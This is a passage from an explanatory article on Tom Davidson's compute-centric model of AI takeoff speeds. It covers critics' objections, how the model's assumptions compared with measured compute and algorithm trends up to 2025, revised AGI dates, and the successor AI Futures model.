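An input can rank high because Davidson gave it a wide range, so the ranking partly reflects how unsure he was. Changing one input at a time also misses the effect of combinations. For example, a narrow gap and a low training requirement speed up takeoff much more when they occur together. Epoch AI called the exercise a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

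### Slower takeoff, earlier AGI

Davidson compared his best-guess dates with those of Bio Anchors for three training requirements. The third column here is the first column divided by the gap.

| FLOP to train AGI | Effective FLOP gap | FLOP for 20% automation | Bio Anchors date | Davidson's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 OOMs | 10³⁰ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 OOMs | 10³² | 2050 | 2044 |
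| 10³⁹ | 6 OOMs | 10³³ | 2062 | 2050 |

The Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI, an easier target, so the true differences between the two models' dates are larger than they look. From the first row to the last, AGI becomes a million times harder to train, but AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work becomes only a thousand times harder. This weaker AI still arrives fairly early and helps with the rest, which is partly why Davidson's date gets only 12 years later while the Bio Anchors date gets 19 years later.

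Both the requirement and the gap change in that table. The effect of the gap alone is clearer if the requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP. With a gap of 2 OOMs, AI can't do 20% of tasks until someone carries out a training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP. With a gap of 6 OOMs, a run of 10³⁰ is enough. Takeoff is longer in the second case, because developers must increase effective compute a million-fold after it begins. But AGI comes sooner, because AI starts helping with research and attracting investment after a training run one ten-thousandth as large.

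In Davidson's experiments with the model, shortening takeoff by two years in this way delayed full automation by about three. His best-guess scenario has takeoff running from about 2039 to 2044. By his rule of thumb, a three-year takeoff would run from about 2044 to 2047. AGI would arrive three years later, but AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work would arrive five years later. Critics have questioned whether this trade-off would hold outside the model.

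Across the 10,000 runs, however, faster takeoffs tend to go with earlier AGI, because the training requirement varies between runs and a low one both brings AGI forward and speeds up takeoff. Evidence for a fast takeoff therefore doesn't show by itself whether AGI is near. If takeoff looks faster because AGI needs less compute than people thought, they have less time. If it looks faster because partial automation is harder than they thought, they have more time before AGI, but less of that time comes after AI has begun to transform the economy.

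Davidson rarely got a takeoff of more than ten years from the model unless he assumed that AGI would take at least 10³⁸ FLOP to train with 2020 algorithms. Once AI was worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, investment and automation increased the size of training runs so quickly that only an extremely high requirement could keep AGI decades away.

The same reasoning made him think AGI by 2060 more likely than he had before. AGI would come later than that only if AI in 2040 were still too weak to bring it about within 20 years, whether by attracting investment or by speeding up research. He thought this would probably happen only if the training requirement were very high and the gap were narrow, so that AI helped little until shortly before it could do everything. He still considered AGI by 2030 unlikely.

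## What faults did critics find in the model?

Davidson reached these conclusions partly by changing the model's inputs and seeing how the dates changed. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, did the same and got a result that looked wrong. The critic raised the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and widened the effective FLOP gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 7. These changes multiply the training compute needed to automate the hardest work by a thousand but leave the requirement for 20% automation at 10³² FLOP. Wake-up happens when AI can do only 6% of tasks, so its date should have stayed the same, but it came about two and a half years earlier.

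### How a harder finish made the start easier

The critic found the cause in the code. Users enter only two numbers about difficulty, the training requirement for AGI and the gap, and the program uses them to calculate the requirement for every other level of automation. It divides the gap into seven equal steps, measured in orders of magnitude, and places each level a fixed number of steps below AGI. The last two columns give the size of the training run as a power of ten, so 32 means 10³² FLOP.

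| Share of tasks automated | Steps below AGI | AGI at 10³⁶, gap of 4 OOMs | AGI at 10³⁹, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 36 | 39 |
| 50% | 4 | 33.7 | 35 |
| 20% | 7 | 32 | 32 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 30 | 28.5 |

The model's steps below 20% automation are the same size as those above it, so widening the gap between 20% and full automation also widens the gaps below 20%. As a result, wake-up can come earlier even when 20% automation gets harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, preferred a requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap of 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Raising these to 10³³ FLOP and 5 OOMs makes 20% automation about three times as hard, but wake-up, at 6% automation, then needs a training run only about a tenth as large.

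According to the critic, Davidson linked the two ends of the scale because if tasks are bunched closely together in difficulty above 20% automation, they are probably bunched below it as well. This makes sense if AI's abilities rise evenly, but not if only the hardest jobs require some compute-heavy kind of training, such as the trial and error behind AlphaStar. The model gives users no way to enter that second assumption. The code also conflicts with Davidson's own view. He expected the distance from about 1% automation to 20% to be at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes the distance from 0% to 20% only half as large. When the critic corrected this, the model's forecast date for AGI moved a little over two years earlier.

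The critic then rewrote the code so that the levels below 20% no longer depend on the gap, and compared the two versions. In one test, AGI becomes a thousand times harder while the difficulty of 20% automation stays the same. Takeoff lasts about 8.6 years in Davidson's version and 11 in the critic's. Part of that difference arises because the new code also moves the 50% level from 10³⁵ FLOP to about 5 × 10³⁶, which slows the middle of takeoff. In the other test, a new technique takes AI from 20% to 100% with almost no extra compute. Davidson's version then delays wake-up by three years and brings AGI forward by a little over one, while the critic's doesn't change the timing of wake-up and brings AGI forward by 3.4 years. Takeoff lasts less than a year in both.

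The fault is real, but whether it makes the forecast too early or too late depends on why the gap is wide or narrow. Davidson's version puts AGI too early and makes takeoff too short if only the last tasks are unusually hard, but puts AGI too late if a new technique closes the gap. Either way, the error is a few years, which is small compared with the forecast's middle 80% range of 2029 to past 2100.

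### From the model to the world

Davidson offered one lesson even to readers who rejected his compute-centric approach: for a given AGI training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The critic found three changes to the model's settings that together make takeoff slower and AGI later. The first keeps the AGI training requirement at 10³⁶ FLOP but widens the gap to 7 orders of magnitude, which by itself slows takeoff and makes AGI arrive earlier. The second lowers rho from −0.5 to −1.25, because whatever makes the later tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI's work on some research tasks to compensate for scarce human work on others. With half of all tasks automated, unlimited AI could then multiply research output by about 3.5 at most, instead of 8. The third removes developers' option of making up for a smaller training run with more compute per problem, because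 businesses might refuse to pay for AI that is expensive to run.

Davidson's rule holds if the only thing that changes is how early partial automation arrives. But someone who starts to expect a slow takeoff has usually learned of some obstacle, which may also delay AGI. This is a good reason not to use the rule for planning.

The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to train. In the critic's scenario, AI automates the easy tasks, developers then run short of good data for the rest, and disappointed investors leave. Takeoff could then last well over a decade even if AGI needs only modest compute. Davidson had found such long takeoffs hard to produce in his model, but the model doesn't include data shortages or investment slumps. He also argued, without relying on the simulation, that AI was already improving fast, so if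 ten more years at that speed weren't enough to get from 20% to 100%, AGI must be extremely hard to train. This argument assumes that fast progress continues, which it doesn't in the critic's scenario. At most, it shows that a long takeoff requires a serious obstacle, which could be something other than compute.

A related difficulty is that people may keep moving to jobs that AI can't yet do, in which case AI that has mastered every task of 2020 hasn't automated everything. Davidson suggested lowering rho and counting the new tasks in the training requirement. The critic replied that the requirement would then depend on the date, which the model is meant to find, because the jobs of 2045 will differ from those of 2030. The critic thought it better to admit that the model doesn't apply to such a future. The objection seems right for long forecasts, where new work would push AGI later and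 lengthen takeoff. It matters less for a three-year takeoff, which leaves little time for new occupations to appear.

These examples reflect a complaint about method. Davidson lists many things the model leaves out and says whether each omission makes the forecast too fast or too slow. The critic objected that this list is useful only if the rest of the model is roughly right, and found no argument in the report that it is. Readers were likely to anchor on the headline numbers anyway, because they came from a mathematical report of more than 200 pages by a large funder. This objection is a reason for wider ranges than the simulations give, but not for expecting a longer or shorter takeoff.

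A commenter on the draft, Ben, had similar doubts about semi-endogenous growth models, which he thought had little evidence behind them. Davidson answered that it was reasonable to distrust any method that predicts technology from research spending, but that he knew of no better one. If research budgets keep growing at their past rate, the model continues past trends, and it departs from them only if budgets grow faster. That is a fair defence of the equations for chips and algorithms, but it doesn't cover the part of the model in which AI takes over research task by task, because no historical trend exists to check that part against.

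*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests a partial test of the model: start the simulation in 2012 and see how well it predicts the next ten years. The reviewer conceded that Davidson had probably fitted some inputs to that decade. The reviewer also asked for the model's earliest surprising predictions, perhaps for 2027, that could show whether it was trustworthy. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, but still considered it close to the best that this kind of analysis could do.

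### Five reasons to expect AGI later

In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Kannegieter accepted the model's central loop, in which better AI attracts money and speeds up research. But he gave five independent reasons why the loop might run more slowly than Davidson thought.

Kannegieter's first criticism was about data. Davidson's equation for effective compute multiplies software, hardware and spending, but leaves out the text and other examples that AI learns from. Kannegieter expected this material to get worse. AI-generated text was spreading across the internet, and models trained on the output of other models tend to lose the rarer parts of the original data. Paying people to write new examples might not help, since one study estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, were using language models to do the work.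 Copyright was another problem. BookCorpus, a collection of books for training language models, contains 788 copies of a notice telling readers to buy the book if they hadn't already. Authors were suing AI companies over copyright, and *The New York Times* had begun to withdraw its articles from training collections.

Davidson agreed with the direction of this argument but thought synthetic data might be better than random text from the internet. Much of Kannegieter's evidence concerns public text, which matters most for the early part of automation. He also mentions a lack of good records of expert work, which is a bigger problem for the model. Nobody has written down most of what experienced professionals know, so the shortage would be worst for the last tasks to be automated, which would delay AGI and lengthen takeoff.

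Kannegieter based his doubts about AI models' abstract reasoning on tests of those available in 2023. On ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, people scored 91% and GPT-4 scored 33%. Models that had learned "A is B" often couldn't work out that B is A. He argued that companies wouldn't trust such systems with work where one unusual case could cause a disaster until developers made a breakthrough, and that its timing was unknown. Davidson replied that abstract reasoning might emerge as models were scaled up, because predicting unfamiliar text well requires some grasp of causes. He accepted that full automation might need new algorithms, such as ones for memory, and that this could delay it significantly.

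AI's later advances in mathematics make it hard to believe that AI will remain unable to reason abstractly. But developers achieved those advances with new training methods as well as more compute, so they don't prove Davidson's assumption that the methods of 2020 would have been enough. Waiting for new ideas would delay AGI, but it would lengthen takeoff only if the wait came after AI could do 20% of tasks.

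The third argument is that automation would raise output less than the model assumes. In the model, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output. Kannegieter expected a smaller gain, and argued that even a factor of 1.5 instead of 2 would weaken every part of the loop. Employers will use AI that is worse than a person if it is cheap enough. If a trader brings in $150,000 a year and earns $100,000, the bank keeps $50,000. If a program brings in $140,000 and there is no salary to pay, the bank keeps all of it, so it replaces the trader and total output falls. Displaced workers may also fail to find equally productive work. Telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation in the twentieth century were ten times as likely as other operators to be in lower-paid occupations a decade later.

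Davidson called his own assumptions about output "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubted that they mattered much, because the share of output invested in AI has far more effect than the size of the economy. His numbers support this for most of the forecast, since faster economic growth adds only a few percentage points to growth in effective compute of more than 90% a year. Slower economic growth would lengthen takeoff only slightly, unless it also discouraged investors and delayed wake-up. AGI could then come much later. Davidson also pointed out that the model already covers another of Kannegieter's points, that automated work becomes a smaller part of the economy. If AI multiplied the number of therapists by 100, the price of therapy would fall, so the industry's value would grow much less than 100-fold.

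### Research teams that duplicate each other's work

Kannegieter's fourth argument is that the model underestimates how much researchers get in one another's way. The model raises research effort to a power, with a best guess of 0.7, before adding it to the total. Ten times as many researchers therefore produce about 5 times as much (10^0.7). Kannegieter noticed that Besiroglu, whose work the model's website cites for this input, had estimated a power of only 0.02 to 0.13. At 0.1, ten times as many researchers produce only about 1.26 times as much. Changing the input from 0.7 to 0.1 moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to 2045 in the public version of the model. Kannegieter expected AI research to be especially wasteful, because rival companies and countries chase the same discoveries and a boom attracts investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones.

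In the discussion under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, a commenter called Daniel replied that secretive competitors and ignorant investors are normal in research, though he accepted that AI might attract more hype than anything before it. With his own preferred settings, the change added three years instead of five. He also found a problem with the equation itself. If AI writes the code and every researcher works twice as fast, the model applies the same penalty for duplicated work as if the number of researchers had doubled, even though nobody new has joined the field.

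Davidson gave further reasons to expect a milder penalty. When a field grows quickly, salaries rise and the average quality of new recruits falls, which makes research look harder to divide than it is. His spending forecasts had already left out the rise in salaries, and extra copies of an AI are no worse than the first. Kannegieter also hadn't considered that a heavier penalty, though it would delay AGI, might make progress near the end of takeoff more sudden. Developers can run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed, and one researcher working ten times as fast does ten times as much without any duplication. The less efficient it is to divide work among many researchers, the larger the gain from switching to fast AI researchers.

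The question came up again in Trammell (2026), *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, which points out that doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, while two research teams that do the same work produce two copies of the same paper. Trammell calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work a missing parameter in models of technological development. Davidson's model has a rough version of it, but as one fixed number. Copies of an AI might coordinate much better than people, since they could share what they learn almost instantly. But that wouldn't stop Microsoft and Google from duplicating each other's research, as Kannegieter replied to a commenter who raised this point.

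### A war over Taiwan

Kannegieter's last argument was that China might invade Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. He estimated that losing TSMC would set AI back by about 20 months, the time its competitors needed to match its technology. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2030 and 40% by 2035, so the expected delay would be 6 to 8 months. That may be too low, because competitors would also have to build enough factories to replace TSMC's output. A commenter expected new American factories to reduce the risk after about five years.

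An average describes this risk poorly, since most futures have no delay and a few have a very long one. An invasion during takeoff would delay AGI and lengthen takeoff, but one that came before AI could do 20% of tasks would delay AGI without necessarily lengthening takeoff.

### A training requirement a million times too high

Other critics thought Davidson's forecast was much too slow. Kokotajlo considered the model the best available and disagreed mainly about one number. In the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he asked readers to replace the training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 3 × 10²⁹, about three million times smaller. He also recommended two smaller changes, undoing Davidson's halving of the returns to software research and reducing the gap to two orders of magnitude. With these changes, AI could do 4% of the tasks in AI research in 2024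 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress would follow in mid-2028.

Kokotajlo had traced most of his disagreement with Cotra to the same number, the training requirement for AGI, and wrote a post to encourage direct debate about it. He asked what researchers could build with 2020 methods and a trillion times more compute, and gave five examples. He argued that anyone who thought one of them would amount to AGI should put much more weight on low training requirements than Cotra did. Another commenter believed that most AI safety researchers would choose a figure between 10²⁹ and 10³³ FLOP, which would put Davidson's best guess far outside the usual range. The commenter cited no survey, and people who expect AGI soon are more likely to go into AI safety, which could bias the field's estimates. Kokotajlo replied that other biases, such as fear of sounding like a crank, push most people the other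 way, and that it was better to argue about the evidence.

The reviewer of the draft also distrusted estimates based on the brain. The reviewer thought artificial networks might match a brain while having only 1% as many connections, because they have less noise, run faster and learn by a different method. That would have put AGI within about one order of magnitude of the largest systems of the time. The reviewer also worried that Davidson measured better algorithms as savings in compute. To the reviewer, "chain of thought" prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, seemed to add a new kind of ability instead of reducing the compute needed for existing ones.

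Davidson had anticipated this objection by publishing results for a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, which brought the predicted arrival of AGI forward by almost ten years. No other objection changes the date as much. It is also the hardest to settle by argument, because estimates based on the brain differ by many orders of magnitude and nobody had trained an AGI. But it leaves the model's structure intact and makes a fast takeoff more likely.

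The blogger Scott Alexander had a similar suspicion for a different reason. In his 2023 review, he noted that forecasters tend to reconsider their inputs when a model gives a crazy answer, and stop when the answer matches what people around them already believe. Davidson's date of 2043 matched current opinion rather well. Cotra had by then moved her own forecast to 2040, and it made little sense for Davidson's to be later, since he had added something that speeds AI up to her model. His date was probably later because he was still using her training requirements from 2020, and had raised them by an order of magnitude. Alexander was less suspicious of the three-year takeoff, because there was no established opinion for it to match.

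He also thought that about 2034 already looked far too late for the wake-up, though he wasn't sure it had happened yet. He saw the wake-up as a gradual process that Davidson had simplified into a single moment for convenience. An earlier wake-up brings AGI forward, but it might make takeoff slower, because developers would use up some of their room for larger training runs before takeoff began.

### Investors, data and sudden jumps

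Davidson himself admitted several gaps in the model. He called its treatment of investment a significant weakness, because companies in the model don't decide how much to spend by comparing costs with expected profits. He noted that AI companies might capture little of the value they create and be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after the world had noticed AI's potential. AGI would then come later and takeoff would last longer. In *Comments from Ryan*, Greenblatt judged that GATE, a later model from Epoch, better represents how money earned from automation flows into new chip factories.

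The model also leaves out the cost of data, which Davidson considered a significant limitation, and the cost of building the practice environments in which AI learns by trial and error. Including these costs would again make takeoff longer and AGI later.

The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to other tasks immediately. Davidson thought this reasonable for a coding assistant that speeds up part of a job, but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He expected delays in moving to other work to slow the general economy much more than AI research, which drives most of takeoff, so they would have little effect on his three-year takeoff estimate.

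Sudden jumps work in the opposite direction, and Davidson allowed for them only by adjusting his probabilities by hand. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect AI to arrive suddenly, often point to how abruptly humans outstripped other apes. One reply is that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for engineering. Davidson tried to improve the argument with a thought experiment in which evolution selects only for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, then accidentally produces humans, who run slowly but eventually build cars and rockets. He considered this only modest evidence that a new technique could make AI improve far faster within months, since it was a single imagined case and AI research differs from evolution. Alexander objected that a new approach needn't depend on reaching any particular amount of compute, and that someone clever enough might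 find it at once. That possibility is a reason to expect both earlier AGI and a shorter takeoff, but Davidson's model offers little basis for estimating how likely it is.

One commenter on the draft asked whether AGI would be too expensive to run to matter at first, since a single copy might need $100 million of chips. The reply was that training an AGI in the model takes about 13 orders of magnitude more computation than running one for a working year, so a developer with enough chips for the training run could run a great many copies. This works with Davidson's high training requirement but less well with a low one. Another commenter said people won't hand over all AI research to systems they don't trust. Davidson agreed that distrust could delay full automation, but he was forecasting AI that *could* do all the research, whether or not anyone let it. But distrust can also delay that capability.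 If people insist on checking everything AI does before it can do all the research, they slow the work of getting it there, which makes takeoff longer and AGI later.

### Slow to spread

The argument about deployment also depends on the distinction between what AI can do and what people use it for. A commenter under *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* expected automation to spread more slowly than the model assumes. The commenter argued that new kinds of robots would cause temporary shortages of things that had never been scarce, and that companies that had recently invested in older equipment would join displaced workers in lobbying to keep it in use. Such delays would slow AI's effect on the economy, but not necessarily the three-year takeoff, which Davidson defined by what AI could do.

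Delays matter more to the model if they affect AI research itself. Davidson allowed for the slow reorganisation of work only by narrowing the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer accepted that this changes the length of takeoff in the right direction, but thought the course of takeoff might look completely different. Progress can speed up without limit only if researchers can use each improvement almost as soon as they find it. If it takes three months to put a better AI to work, researchers spend those months using the old one, however fast they think. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that such delays would shrink towards zero or to include them in the simulation. Even short delays could matter near the end of takeoff, when software in the model doubles every 0.2 years. Such delays would make takeoff longer and AGI slightly later.

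Slow deployment in the wider economy might not last, either. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggested that a company with AI good enough to do its research might prefer to keep it for that purpose instead of selling it. The public would see little change until the company began to release much stronger systems, whose effects could then arrive very quickly. Highly capable AI might also help overcome barriers to its own use, for example by making an honest case to regulators that it could cure diseases.

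## How have its assumptions held up against events?

Most of these criticisms concern the model's structure. By 2025, forecasters could also check Davidson's inputs, and that year John Crox updated the model with trend estimates from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison in his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, to explain why Cotra's forecast had missed. Crox and Alexander both found that effective compute had grown much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected.

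### What grew faster than expected

| Growth per year | Assumed | Measured up to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | about 2.2 times | about 2.5 times |
| FLOP per dollar | about 1.3 times | 1.35 to 1.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3 times |
| Effective compute | 2.5 to 3.6 times | 10.7 to 12 times |

The assumed growth in spending combines three annual growth rates that the public version of the model uses before wake-up: 19% for the share of world output spent on chips, 55% for the share of those chips used in the largest training run, and 3% for the economy. In the last row, the first figure for assumed growth and the last figure for measured growth are Crox's. The other two are Alexander's.

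Crox described AI as scaling five times faster than the model had estimated, comparing 12-fold yearly growth in effective compute with 2.5-fold. In orders of magnitude (OOMs), the scale Davidson used for the effective FLOP gap, growth was about 1.1 a year instead of 0.4, or 2.7 times as fast. With Alexander's figures, it was less than twice as fast. Even so, effective compute was already growing faster than the average of 0.8 OOMs a year in Davidson's best-guess simulation of takeoff, when AI was supposed to be doing much of the research. At the measured rate, developers would cross a gap of 4 OOMs in just under four years with no further help from AI.

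Cotra and Davidson estimated spending and hardware almost correctly, and Astral Codex Ten says they more or less predicted the construction of giant data centres. They left out the length of training runs, which also grew, but algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7.

Davidson assumed that software for training AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative, since most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. Tripling every year means doubling in under eight months, which is faster than any rate in the one-to-two-year range.

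The error began with Cotra, who wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model. She started from the image-recognition trend that Davidson also used, and both assumed slower progress for more advanced AI. In instantaneous rates, she lowered the trend from 52% a year to 28%, while the measured rate for recent AI is about 110%. Her caution therefore explains about 30% of the error, and the choice of image recognition explains the rest. Later research found that measured progress differs tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

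Epoch's figure of 3 is uncertain because Epoch had few data points, combined different tests, and couldn't separate better algorithms from better training data. The figure also doesn't show why software improved so fast, which matters for what happens once AI does the research. If research effort grew by only 20% a year, as Davidson assumed, each doubling of cumulative research must have produced about 5.5 doublings of software, slightly more than the top of his range. Crox kept Davidson's 1.25 doublings of software per doubling of research and assumed that research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 ≈ 3. Cunningham and colleagues found that researchers, compute and efficiency had all roughly tripled each year, which fits Crox's explanation better. Fast software progress in the past is therefore weak evidence for an explosion later.

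### The dates that corrected inputs give

Crox also corrected the training requirement for AGI. He guessed that the best AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. As a check, he reasoned that a researcher earning $500,000 a year would probably pay at least $500 a month for AI tools, which is a little over 1% of their salary. He estimated that the best late-2024 systems were trained with about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so Crox calculated that full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, one five-thousandth of Davidson's estimate of 10³⁶.

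| Change to the public version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The starting date is 2040 because Crox used the public version's default settings, while 2043 is the median of Davidson's 10,000 runs.

The lower training requirement has the larger effect, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Epoch measured growth from published data on many systems, whereas Crox's 2.5% is a judgment about what AI could do. The exact percentage matters far less than the assumed distance from there to full automation. A guess of 1% raises the requirement only to 5 × 10³² FLOP, but if the distance is 8 orders of magnitude instead of 6, AGI needs about 10³⁵ FLOP.

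Crox's settings may also exaggerate the growth in compute. To make the largest run's share of the world's chips grow 2.5-fold a year, he entered a rate of 1.5. If that rate is instantaneous, like Davidson's other growth rates, the share actually grows 4.5-fold a year. The error is limited because the share can't rise above a tenth of the world's chips, but the corrected dates are probably a little too early.

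A simple calculation gives a rough check without the simulation. If the largest training run used 10²⁷ effective FLOP in late 2024 and that figure grows by 10.7 to 12 times a year, it reaches 2 × 10³² around the start of 2030 and 10³⁶ during 2033. These dates leave out any further speed-up from AI but also assume that growth never slows. Crox expected it to slow by about 2030, because each company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training.

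Crox worked out three scenarios in spreadsheets that left out most of the model's feedback between AI and research. Full automation came in 2027 or 2028 in the central scenario, in 2026 in the aggressive one and in 2035 in the conservative one, for a mean of about 2030. Epoch's numbers alone moved the model's date only to late 2034, and Crox's lower training requirement accounted for the rest of the shift to 2030, although Astral Codex Ten attributes the 2030 date entirely to Epoch's numbers. In contrast to Crox, Alexander thought Cotra's estimates of the training requirement had held up well, given how far AI had come and how far it still seemed to have to go.

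Crox's corrections changed the date of takeoff much more than its length. In the corrected model, the period from 20% to 100% automation began in 2026 instead of 2036 and lasted two to three years, compared with four at the original settings.

### Why nobody can read off the percentage

Davidson's scale counts what organisations could profitably hand to AI within a year, whether or not they have tried. He acknowledged in the *Takeoff speeds report* that most of his measures were "not straightforwardly measurable, at least not today". Every available indicator covers only part of what the scale counts.

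Revenue measures what customers pay for, not the work that AI could do but doesn't yet. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach about $80 billion by December 2026. Tenfold growth, which only Anthropic had sustained for several years, would bring it to $200 billion. By Davidson's yardstick, automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output, and automating 20% would add about $10 trillion. Taken at face value, either revenue projection corresponds to automating less than 0.5% of cognitive tasks.

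AI may cost far less than the people it could replace. If its price were a tenth of their wages, $200 billion of revenue would represent $2 trillion of work, or 4% of tasks. For AI to be capable of 20% of tasks, organisations would have to be using only a fifth of what it could readily do for them. That is possible, since Davidson expected adoption to lag behind ability by years, but revenue figures aren't enough to confirm it. If revenue keeps growing 4.1-fold a year from $20 billion, it will pass $10 trillion in the spring of 2030.

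Tests of ability measure something closer to Davidson's "could". In late 2024, the best models matched human researchers given about four hours on the same machine-learning problems. By February 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, AI could do many tasks that take people hours and was close to managing a full day's work. But these are mostly self-contained programming problems with clearly scorable answers. They are weak evidence of how much of a nurse's or a manager's work AI could take over, and those jobs account for far more of the world's pay.

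### Has takeoff begun?

The evidence doesn't show that AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks across the whole economy, and revenue makes it doubtful. AI probably can readily automate 20% of AI research tasks, which Davidson timed separately, at least at one company. By August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. In Crox's central scenario, AI could do a fifth of AI research by the end of 2026. Davidson's model, with settings Kokotajlo chose in 2023, had given 32% for that year. Davidson's own median date for reaching 20% of research tasks was late 2036.

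Anthropic's 26% figure doesn't quite match Davidson's measure. It counts work done in 2026, including some that nobody would have paid a person to do, while Davidson's scale weights tasks from 2020 by their pay. His research measure also includes chip design and other hardware research, which Anthropic's figure leaves out.

Another way to estimate the percentage is to look at how much research has sped up. Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported on 10 November that METR has estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration coming from AI. AI alone would then account for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which on Davidson's figures means that nearly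 40% of research tasks are automated. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. If the total were 1.3 times, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and the share of tasks automated would be below 20%.

If AI can already do a fifth of AI research, the first tasks needed much less compute to automate than Davidson's best guess assumed. Two more years of growth at the measured rate would bring Crox's late-2024 figure to about 10²⁹ effective FLOP. In Davidson's best-guess version, AI trained with less than 10³⁰ can't automate anything in the general economy, and research tasks are only slightly easier.

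Crox responded by shifting the whole scale down, so that full automation also needs less compute. But the early tasks could need less compute even if the last ones do not. If 20% automation of research came at 10²⁹ FLOP and full automation still needs 10³⁶, the gap is 7 orders of magnitude instead of 4. At the measured growth rate, closing it would take more than six years unless AI speeds up the work further. The record up to December 2026 fits both a short takeoff that is nearly over and a long one that started early.

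The central assumption of the compute-centric approach has held up better than its numerical estimates. Alexander notes that progress since 2020 has been mostly smooth and that larger training runs have kept producing better AI, with no change so large that effective compute stopped being a useful measure. In his view, the move in 2024 to reasoning models, which spend more computation on each problem, changed the trend without breaking it. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and relies on effective compute, wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught".

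### A model based on AI's record instead of the brain

That group had published its own successor to Davidson's model, the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025. It keeps effective compute, diminishing returns to research and the feedback from AI to AI research, but replaces the brain-based estimate of the training requirement with METR's measurements of AI's "time horizon". This is the length of coding task that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The model extends the trend in time horizons until AI can work independently for long enough to do all of a company's coding.

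The model uses milestones inside an AI company instead of percentages of world pay. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher makes the company's human researchers obsolete too, which also requires "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The last milestone is superintelligence. A company can observe these milestones more easily than Davidson's 20%, but the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy, all of which Davidson included.

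The new model also corrected the group's April 2025 model, which had left out the diminishing returns that Davidson included in his. This correction and a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding pushed the forecast for full coding automation back by about two years. With Lifland's settings, the total delay was three to five years, due more to changes in the model than to new evidence about AI. After further adjustments, Lifland's median forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's was 2030. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of the Automated Coder. This period isn't directly comparable to Davidson's three years because it starts later, at full coding automation, and ends beyond AGI.

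METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model for having 33 parameters, compared with 8 in its own. One of them controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Nobody can yet measure that parameter well, so the new model, like Davidson's, produces a date that depends heavily on an input with little evidence behind it.

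In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they preferred, extends "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

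log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

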